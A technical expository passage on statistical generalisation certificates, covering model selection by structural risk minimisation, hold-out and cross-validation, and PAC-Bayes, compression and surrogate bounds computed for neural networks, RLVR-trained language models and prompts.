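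If a rule minimises a valid certificate, we can identify the problem on which it fails. In the interval problem with a large sample, the constant function has a certificate only slightly above its error rate on noisy labels, and the selected function's certificate is no higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected function is therefore nearly as good as the constant one. The theorem then implies that the rule must fail on the parities, where it selects a simple class although a complex one would have predicted perfectly. A valid certificate therefore protects against overfitting but not against choosing too simple a class.

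The construction is artificial. The two problems must be tuned to the sample size, and Kearns and colleagues concede that the sudden drop for parities may be unusual in practice. The theorem also assumes that the penalty depends on the data only through the training error. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi study penalties that violate this assumption, such as the largest difference, over the class, between a predictor's errors on the two halves of the sample. For classification, one can compute this difference by flipping the labels in one half and minimising the training error.

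Hold-out validation also has a guarantee. Suppose it sets aside a fraction γ of the n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true risk is at most that of any other selection method trained on (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the candidates' held-out errors. With explicit constants, the added term is about 0.15 for 1,000 candidates, 1,000 held-out emails and δ = 0.05, so the guarantee is far weaker than the performance in the experiment. Because the guarantee compares hold-out only with methods trained on (1 − γ)n examples, it also doesn't account for the loss from training on fewer examples, which can be large if the learning curve drops suddenly between (1 − γ)n and n.

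### The dispute over regression

A later argument concerned regression, where a model predicts a number and the loss is usually the squared error. In their 2001 textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman compared structural risk minimisation with two standard criteria and concluded that it "performs poorly overall". The first, the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), adds 2dσ²/n to the training error of a model with d parameters, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the sample size. The second, the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), replaces the 2 with ln n, so its penalty is larger for all but the smallest samples.

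Cherkassky and Ma (2003), in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression*, repeated the comparison for linear models, subset selection and nearest-neighbour regression. They found that structural risk minimisation beat AIC on every data set and performed about as well as BIC. They attributed the difference from the book's results to its loose application of the method. They also stressed that the method needs an accurate VC dimension, and proposed a new estimate for nearest neighbours.

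Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2003) replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"*, denying that they had contrived examples to make the method look bad. But they admitted "careless errors" in the original simulation, some of which Cherkassky and Ma had found in the source code. They had corrected the errors from the second printing on and changed the verdict to "mixed".

The corrected experiment used 100 training sets of only 80 examples in each of four settings, two of them classification problems. AIC did well in all four, and BIC did nearly as well. The complexity measures were still rough. For subset selection, the experiment used the number of chosen variables as the VC dimension, but this count ignores the search for the best subset. For k nearest neighbours, it used n/k, which may not be the VC dimension.

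Both sides used a practical formula for squared error:

R ≤ R̂/(1 − √(p − p ln p + (ln n)/(2n))), where p = d/n

It is a special case of Vapnik's multiplicative certificate, whose root contains

a₁(d(ln(a₂n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n

with constants a₁ and a₂. Setting both constants to 1 gives p − p ln p + ln(4/δ)/n. This equals the expression in the practical formula exactly when ln(4/δ) is half of ln n, that is, when

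δ = 4/√n

In this formula, the confidence level depends on the sample size. At n = 10,000, δ is 0.04. At n = 80, as in the textbook experiment, it is 0.45, so the nominal confidence is only 55%, and below 16 examples δ would exceed 1. The nominal level is not guaranteed either, because the constants were chosen for practical performance. The multiplicative certificate also requires a known limit on how heavy the tail of the loss can be, but the formula sets the corresponding factor to 1.

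The VC formula penalises extra parameters heavily. With 80 examples, it multiplies the training error by 2.05 for d = 5 and by 2.79 for d = 10, so a model with ten parameters is preferred to one with five only if its training error is at least 27% lower. Akaike's older rule, with the factor (1 + p)/(1 − p), requires a reduction of 12%. *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* lists both factors and notes that the VC factor becomes infinite before the polynomial has as many coefficients as there are data points. At n = 80 this happens at d = 63.

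The dispute is weak evidence about certificates as limits on risk, because it concerned a ranking formula on small samples and the outcome depended on how each side measured complexity. Neither these comparisons nor the intervals experiment tested the additive form against the quadratic one.

### A valid number or a good ranking

A certificate can rank models correctly without being close to the true risk. If every candidate's limit is 0.2 too high, the order is still correct. Ranking errors come from differences in this excess between candidates. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* gives a related condition for risk estimates. Selection finds a best model as long as the errors in the estimates are below a certain fraction of the gap between the best risk and the next best. A certificate can be a reliable upper limit and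 still fail this condition if its margin grows too fast with complexity, as the logarithmic version of Vapnik's rule did at n = 2,000.

If the team needs a valid limit on the selected model's risk, the limit must hold with the stated probability even after selection, and how well it ranks the candidates is secondary. Held-out errors also need the union bound if the team uses them to choose. For the filter with 10 mistakes on 1,000 held-out emails, the binomial limit was 0.0169. If the team picked that filter from 1,000 candidates by its held-out error, it must invert the binomial tail at δ/1,000, which raises the limit to 0.0285. The team could avoid this increase by computing the limit on a second held-out set that it didn't use to choose.

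*K-fold cross-validation* uses data more efficiently. It splits the sample into k parts, trains k times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the errors on the omitted parts. Every example helps with both training and testing, but the k results are not independent. Kearns and colleagues expected this to do little harm on many problems, though they could not extend their theorem to k-fold cross-validation. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds* proves guarantees for k-fold selection in terms of VC dimension. It says that the method works very well in practice but often lacks a strong theoretical basis, and that the paper's bounds may be too pessimistic for practical use.

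*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) combines the two approaches. It bounds a model's test error by its k-fold error plus a correction for instability, meaning how much the trained model changes when some of the data change. Of two candidates with the same k-fold error, the more stable one has the lower bound. The correction also contains the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n, which is the same penalty as in structural risk minimisation with equal weights. The bound suggests choosing the model with the smallest weighted sum of k-fold error and instability. Because the bound may be conservative, the paper uses held-out data rather than the bound to set the weight on instability.

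Holding out data is most harmful when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues make this point about language models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe, because labelled data for this task can be limited. Their certificates hold for every judge in the class at once, so the researchers can use the same examples to train a judge, choose its configuration and certify it. They also object that a held-out limit depends only on the held-out error and the sample size, so it gives little insight into which properties of a model help it generalise.

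A team can choose a model by one criterion and certify it by another. If the shares δw_k are fixed in advance, the certificates for all classes hold simultaneously, so they remain valid however the team makes its final choice. Suppose the team in the earlier example uses k-fold cross-validation and selects the class of filters with up to 50 rules. It can then retrain on all 10,000 emails and report the certificate for that class. If the retrained filter has the training error in the table, its limit is 0.0562, which is 0.0101 above the smallest certificate. The team needs no further correction for having used cross-validation.

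## Certificates computed for neural networks and language models

Even a small neural network has too many weights for the finite-class certificate to be useful. For example, a ten-class image classifier with 9,946 weights of 32 bits each belongs to a class of 2^318,272 members. With 50,000 training images, K is about 4.4 and the additive margin is 1.49. Exact kl inversion never gives a bound above 1, but even with no training mistakes its bound is 0.988, which is worse than the 0.9 error rate of random guessing. For a language model with 4 billion 16-bit weights and half a million training examples, K is about 89,000.

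Bounds based on the size of the weights instead of their number can be even worse. Bazinet and colleagues computed such a bound for two ordinary networks. The upper limit on the error rate was about 3 million for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 4 × 10^19 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### What replaces the parameter count

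Useful certificates for large networks replace ln|H| with a quantity that depends on the trained network itself. There are three common choices.

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the divergence KL(Q‖P) between a posterior Q and a prior P. Both usually give each weight its own normal distribution. If the prior has standard deviation σ, moving a weight's mean by s adds s²/(2σ²) to the divergence, and halving its standard deviation adds 0.32. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds nothing. A network with a million weights can therefore have a small divergence if most of them can vary freely without affecting the predictions.

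*Model compression* bounds the true risk using the length of the trained network's description. Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that can describe many networks. If the trained network takes C bits to describe, ln|H| is replaced by C ln 2 plus about 2 ln C, where the second term allows a decoder to tell where the description ends. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits gives an additive margin of 0.084. The code may refer to anything fixed beforehand. If it refers to the weights of a pretrained model, only the changes to that model need describing.

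*Sample compression* identifies a predictor by the training examples that determine it. Suppose the spam team can reproduce its filter exactly by training on 100 of its 10,000 emails. There are about e^557 ways to choose those 100, and the filter's error on the other 9,900 serves as the training error. Bazinet and colleagues' formula gives a margin of 0.170 at δ = 0.05. If the filter makes no mistakes on the 9,900, exact kl inversion gives a limit of 0.056. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm builds such a subset by repeatedly retraining and adding an example that the current network handles badly.

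### Training a network on its own certificate

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, so the certificate can be the training objective. At each step, a program draws weights from Q, computes the loss on a batch, and adjusts the means and variances to lower the certificate. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári used the quadratic form this way in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019). Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues developed the method in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021). According to García-Pérez and colleagues, objectives based on the quadratic form did much better in that paper's experiments than those based on the additive form.

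García-Pérez and colleagues compare the quadratic form with their own closed form and with exact kl inversion on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST. The prior is centred on random initial weights, so it does not depend on the data, and δ is 0.025. They estimate the randomised network's training error by drawing 150,000 networks from Q.

| Training objective | KL/n | Training error | Certified error | Test error |
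|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic form | 0.033 | 0.301 | 0.425 | 0.292 |
| R̂ + K + √(2KR̂) | 0.065 | 0.174 | 0.335 | 0.163 |
| Exact kl inversion | 0.052 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 0.197 |

All three certified errors agree with the values obtained by inverting the kl bound exactly from the training error and K, whichever formula was used in training. The 0.09 gap between the first two rows therefore comes from a difference between the trained networks. For the network in the first row, the quadratic form would give a certified error of 0.479.

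Training on the exact limit does not produce the lowest limit because the objectives replace 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient, with a bounded log loss. That loss is much smaller than the 0-1 error (0.058 against 0.207 in the last row), which changes how much extra training loss is worth accepting for a smaller K. García-Pérez and colleagues' explanation, that their closed form happens to underweight K and so offsets the mismatch, is doubtful. At the values where training ended, the form's derivatives give K more weight relative to the loss than exact inversion does (0.90 against 0.75).

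They then correct for the mismatch directly. The 0-1 error is roughly proportional to the log loss during training, so they multiply the gradient of the log loss by the current ratio of 0-1 error to log loss. This lowers the certified errors to 0.345 for the quadratic form, 0.329 for the new form and 0.325 for exact inversion. Finally, they multiply the gradient of K by a tuned coefficient, which brings all three objectives to 0.315.

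The objectives tie because each one's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training loss and K. Changing the coefficient can turn one objective's weights into another's, so a good minimum of one is also a stationary point of the others for some coefficient. The formula only sets the default balance, and the quadratic form's default puts too much weight on K here. Tuning raises its KL/n from 0.033 to 0.107, which at a limit of 0.315 corresponds to a training error of about 12%.

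Tuning the coefficient needs no correction to δ, because it only affects which posterior the training finds. But García-Pérez and colleagues also tried prior standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08, and choosing the one with the lowest certificate requires a union bound. With ten candidate values, this would add only 0.00004 to K. The main drawback of tuning is the repeated training, which the exact gradient largely avoids because it reaches 0.325 without tuning.

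### The "first" certificate for CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the best certified error is 0.738, for a four-layer network with 9,946 weights trained to minimise the exact limit. The quadratic objective gives 0.841 for the same network. A network with 315,722 weights does slightly worse, at 0.758. For larger networks, training leaves Q at the prior and the certificate is vacuous.

Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 existed before these, although García-Pérez and colleagues call theirs the first. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had certified CIFAR-10 networks with priors trained on part of the data, and Lotfi and colleagues had published compression certificates for CIFAR-10 in 2022, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. The claim holds at most for networks with a normal distribution on every weight and a prior not trained on any of the data.

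García-Pérez and colleagues set data-dependent priors aside because, they argue, the method becomes a train-test split with added complexity on CIFAR-10, where the posterior hardly moves from the prior. Results from Bazinet and colleagues support this. They trained a prior on 60% or 70% of their training images and certified the posterior on the rest. The certified error was 14.0%, about a fifth of 0.738, but the divergence was only 1.6, so almost all the learning had taken place before the certifying data were used.

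### Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) certify models trained this way in four domains. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights.

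A complete description of the model would be far too long, so they describe only its difference from the original. The usual way to keep this difference small is *LoRA*, which adds a product of two narrow matrices to each frozen weight matrix. The same researchers' post on the blog ddkang, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, estimates that a penalty of about 0.1 with 500,000 prompts allows a description of only a few kilobytes. But the smallest standard LoRA adapter is more than 500 times as large.

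They learn with many parameters and then transfer the result to a model with few. They first train a teacher with a large LoRA adapter. A student with 3,984 adjustable numbers, 16 in each of 249 places, then generates its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. They round each of the student's numbers to one of five values and compress the list. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its description is on average 14,796 times shorter. Training a student of this size directly on the rewards lowers the certified accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

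The random choice of tokens needs separate treatment, because a model may answer a prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Zhu and colleagues use the *Gumbel-max trick*. They add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total, which gives every token the same probability as ordinary sampling. Since the noise does not depend on the model, they can treat it as part of the data, and the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model.

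With m prompts and 64 answers to each, the additive margin is (1 + 1/8)√(K/2), where the 1/8 is 1/√64 and accounts for randomness in the answers. Estimating accuracy on a random 4,096 of the prompts instead of all of them adds another 0.022 at δ = 0.05. The paper's formula and compressed sizes give the following values.

| Domain | Prompts | Compressed size | K | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
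| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 0.0118 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 0.0047 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 0.0059 | 0.083 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 0.0022 | 0.060 |

Each student fits in less than a kilobyte. The programming and general-knowledge students are smaller because over 80% of their numbers round to the same value near zero. The certified accuracies are 6–11 points below the students' measured accuracies and 9–51 points above those of the original model. The largest gain is on Text-to-SQL (translating a request into a database query), where the original model solves only about 5% of tasks in the required format, compared with 25% of the mathematics problems.

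Zhu and colleagues do not try kl inversion, but its result is easy to calculate. One can also drop the separate allowance for random answers, because the average loss over the 64 answers to a prompt lies between 0 and 1, has the true risk as its mean, and is independent from one prompt to the next. The kl bound therefore applies directly, with each prompt and its noise as a single example. The table shows certified accuracies for the mathematics student at three hypothetical measured accuracies. The last two columns use kl inversion to get from the 4,096 prompts to the full set, with δ split equally between the two sources of error.

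| Measured accuracy | Published additive bound | Quadratic form | Exact kl inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.356 | 0.403 |
| 0.7 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.606 |
| 0.9 | 0.791 | 0.822 | 0.832 |

Exact inversion would gain about one point for a model that is right half the time, mostly by dropping the separate allowance, and four points for a model that is right 90% of the time. The quadratic form would be a poor choice unless the student makes few mistakes.

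The guarantee has two gaps. The first is small and comes from choosing among rounding levels. Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels and reported the tightest bound, adding 4 bits to the description to account for the choice. If they measured all ten on the same 4,096 prompts, the term for using a subset also needs a union bound, which would raise it from 0.022 to 0.028.

The other problem could matter more. The proof assumes that the original model, which serves as the prior, does not depend on the certifying prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, and some of the general-knowledge questions come from benchmarks that had been public for years, such as ARC and MMLU. If the model's earlier training included some of these questions, the prior depends on part of the data and the assumption fails. Testing on held-out questions from the same benchmarks would not solve this.

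### Certifying a prompt

Changing only the prompt leaves all the weights fixed, so the description of what was learned can be very short. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) use only 150–300 examples to search for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech in online comments. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. Akinwande and colleagues had earlier used such a prior with about 10,000 examples and obtained certificates within a few percentage points of the test error.

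With so little data, the prior has to be good, so they condition it on a short introduction saying that the text to follow is a prompt for detecting hate speech. After this introduction, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a log probability of −17.4, which adds 17.4 to the numerator of K. Its training error is 13.1%, its test error is 11.2%, and its certificate is 0.468 with 90% confidence. When the search maximises accuracy alone, it finds a long prompt with a log probability of −83.3, a lower training error of 8.7%, and a higher certificate of 1.63.

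Madras and colleagues print the Tolstikhin–Seldin formula, which gives 0.612 with 160 examples, but the 0.468 they report matches the tighter form R̂ + K + √(2KR̂). K is large here (0.143), so the additive form gives a tighter bound than either formula, at 0.399, and exact kl inversion gives 0.370.

The search procedure may also make the bound invalid. The theorem assumes a fixed n, but the procedure tests promising prompts on more examples than unpromising ones, so n depends on the results. A union bound over all sample sizes up to 160 would account for this and add 0.032 to K.

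### Certifying an unmodified network through a surrogate

People often object that these certificates apply to a model that nobody would otherwise use. In the MNIST experiment, the randomised network with the 0.335 certificate misclassifies 16.3% of the test digits. Setting each weight to its mean reduces the error to 9.6%, but the certificate does not cover the resulting network. An ordinary network that Bazinet and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassifies 0.5%. For RLVR, the loss in performance is smaller, and a company could deploy the certified student.

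Bazinet and colleagues propose a way to certify the ordinary network as it is. They train a second, simpler model, the *surrogate*, which has a good certificate of its own. If the target network is wrong on an example, then either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

R(target) ≤ R(surrogate) + P(target and surrogate disagree)

Estimating the probability of disagreement takes fresh examples but no labels. For 0-1 loss, the number of disagreements is binomial, so inverting the binomial tail bounds this probability, as for a held-out certificate. The target's size and training method do not matter.

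The table gives the certified error of the target at δ = 0.01 for different surrogates. The targets' actual test errors are 0.5% on MNIST and 5.8% on CIFAR-10.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes network | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn network | 3.9% | 57.1% |

The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 shows why the limits are so far above the actual errors. Its test error is 15.0% and its own certificate is 20.2%. The target's error is 9.1 points lower than the surrogate's, so the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of images. The limit on the target's error adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so it is at least 24%, even with unlimited data. In general, this method cannot give a limit below the surrogate's true risk, and a target that is much better than its surrogate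 gets a worse certificate than one that copies it.

Training the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled examples can reduce the disagreement. The disagreement bound must then hold for every possible surrogate, so the surrogate's complexity enters the certificate twice. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. They used a loss with a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT's certificate is 0.059 and its test loss is 0.012. GPT-2's test loss is slightly lower, at 0.010, but its surrogate imitated it less well, and its certificate is 0.152.

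A limit on disagreement is also useful without a certificate for the surrogate. When Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of these two models in 4 bits, the upper limit on disagreement with the originals was about 2% for the best versions. A company that replaces a model with such a version knows that the error rate rises by at most about two points, even if it has no useful limit on either error rate.

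### Held-out data usually gives a lower limit

Researchers who compute certificates from training data often concede that a held-out set would give a lower one. García-Pérez and colleagues call PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks "significantly weaker" than estimates from a train-test split. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, also concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed language model would give a lower certificate.

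Their own certificate uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They replace the state of one layer with this approximation and count the sets of P features that the approximation could use. For GPT-2 Small, the certified loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The loss on the 70,000 sequences used to compute the certificate is 7.37.

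The next table compares each published certificate with a rough held-out limit at the same δ. For the mathematics student, the figures are margins, and the held-out margin comes from Zhu and colleagues' theorem for fresh data. The other held-out limits are calculated from the reported errors, assuming held-out sets of the standard 10,000 test digits for MNIST, the 9,000 images set aside to measure disagreement for CIFAR-10, and half of the 160 labelled comments for the prompt.

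| Model | Published certificate | Held-out limit |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised MNIST network | 0.335 | 0.173 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 0.174 | 0.066 |
| RLVR mathematics student (margin) | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| Hate-speech prompt | 0.468 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 Small (bits per token) | 14.84 | 7.7 |

Labels are not scarce in the RLVR experiment, so the main argument for using training data does not apply. Each training run takes 200 steps with 64 prompts each, or at most 12,800 prompts. Trying three learning rates for the teacher and three for the student therefore uses at most 76,800 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. Evaluating the student on 4,096 of the unused prompts would not reduce the data available for training, and it would shrink the margin by more than three-quarters. The unused prompts also help make the published margin small, because K divides the description length by all 456,285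 prompts.

The argument is stronger for the hate-speech task, since a search with 80 comments may well find a worse prompt than a search with 160. But the held-out limit would still be below 0.370, the best limit from the training data, unless the error on the 80 held-out comments rose above about 25%.

Surrogates have a clearer advantage when fresh examples are plentiful but labels are expensive. Computing the 0.066 for CIFAR-10 requires labels for all 9,000 images, whereas the surrogate method can use those images unlabelled. It still needs labelled data to certify the surrogate. Its best results come from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the training data, with a held-out certificate computed on labelled images that were used to train the target but not the surrogate.

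### Does a certificate explain why a network generalises?

Some researchers instead hope to use certificates to learn why networks with so many weights do well on new data, which a held-out error does not explain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal defend their looser bound on these grounds, because it breaks the risk into a training loss, an approximation error and a complexity term.

It is unclear whether the complexity term identifies the cause. The term uses P ln(em/P) as an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features from a dictionary of m. For GPT-2 Small, m is 24,576 and P is 24,399, so nearly every feature is in use and the formula gives about 24,575. The exact logarithm is about 1,046, because choosing 24,399 features is the same as choosing 177 to leave out. Using the exact count lowers the certificate from 14.84 bits to about 9.3.

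This undermines their comparison between models. They report that Gemma-2B has a lower complexity term than GPT-2 Small, although it is much larger, and conclude that larger models learn more compressible representations. But when P is close to m, their formula gives a value close to m, and Gemma's dictionary has only 16,384 features. Their other evidence, which does not depend on this formula, is that with a small calibration sample, Gemma's inputs needed features outside the chosen set 10% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-2.

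*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) raises a more general objection. It constructs problems in which gradient descent reliably finds a predictor with low true risk, yet for nearly every training sample there is another, equally typical sample on which the learned predictor is almost always wrong. A two-sided uniform bound has to cover that predictor on that other sample, so it is nearly vacuous, even when the class is restricted to predictors that gradient descent produces.

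In these examples, the error on the sample is far above the true risk. A certificate only has to bound how far the true risk exceeds the error on the sample, so these examples alone do not rule out a tight certificate. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) responds differently, by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate with a higher training error and separately bounding the difference between the surrogate and the original predictor. Bazinet and colleagues' certificates have the same structure, but in their experiments the surrogate that gives the tightest result is certified on held-out data, and a held-out certificate does not explain why the original predictor generalises.

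García-Pérez and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes can explain generalisation, at least in its present state. The divergence tends to grow with the number of weights, but a trained network varies in far fewer directions than it has weights, and the difference increases with depth. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding a layer raised the best certified error from 0.738 to 0.756, although deeper networks are usually more accurate on such images. They suggest designing architectures to suit the theory, or certificates that take the architecture into account.
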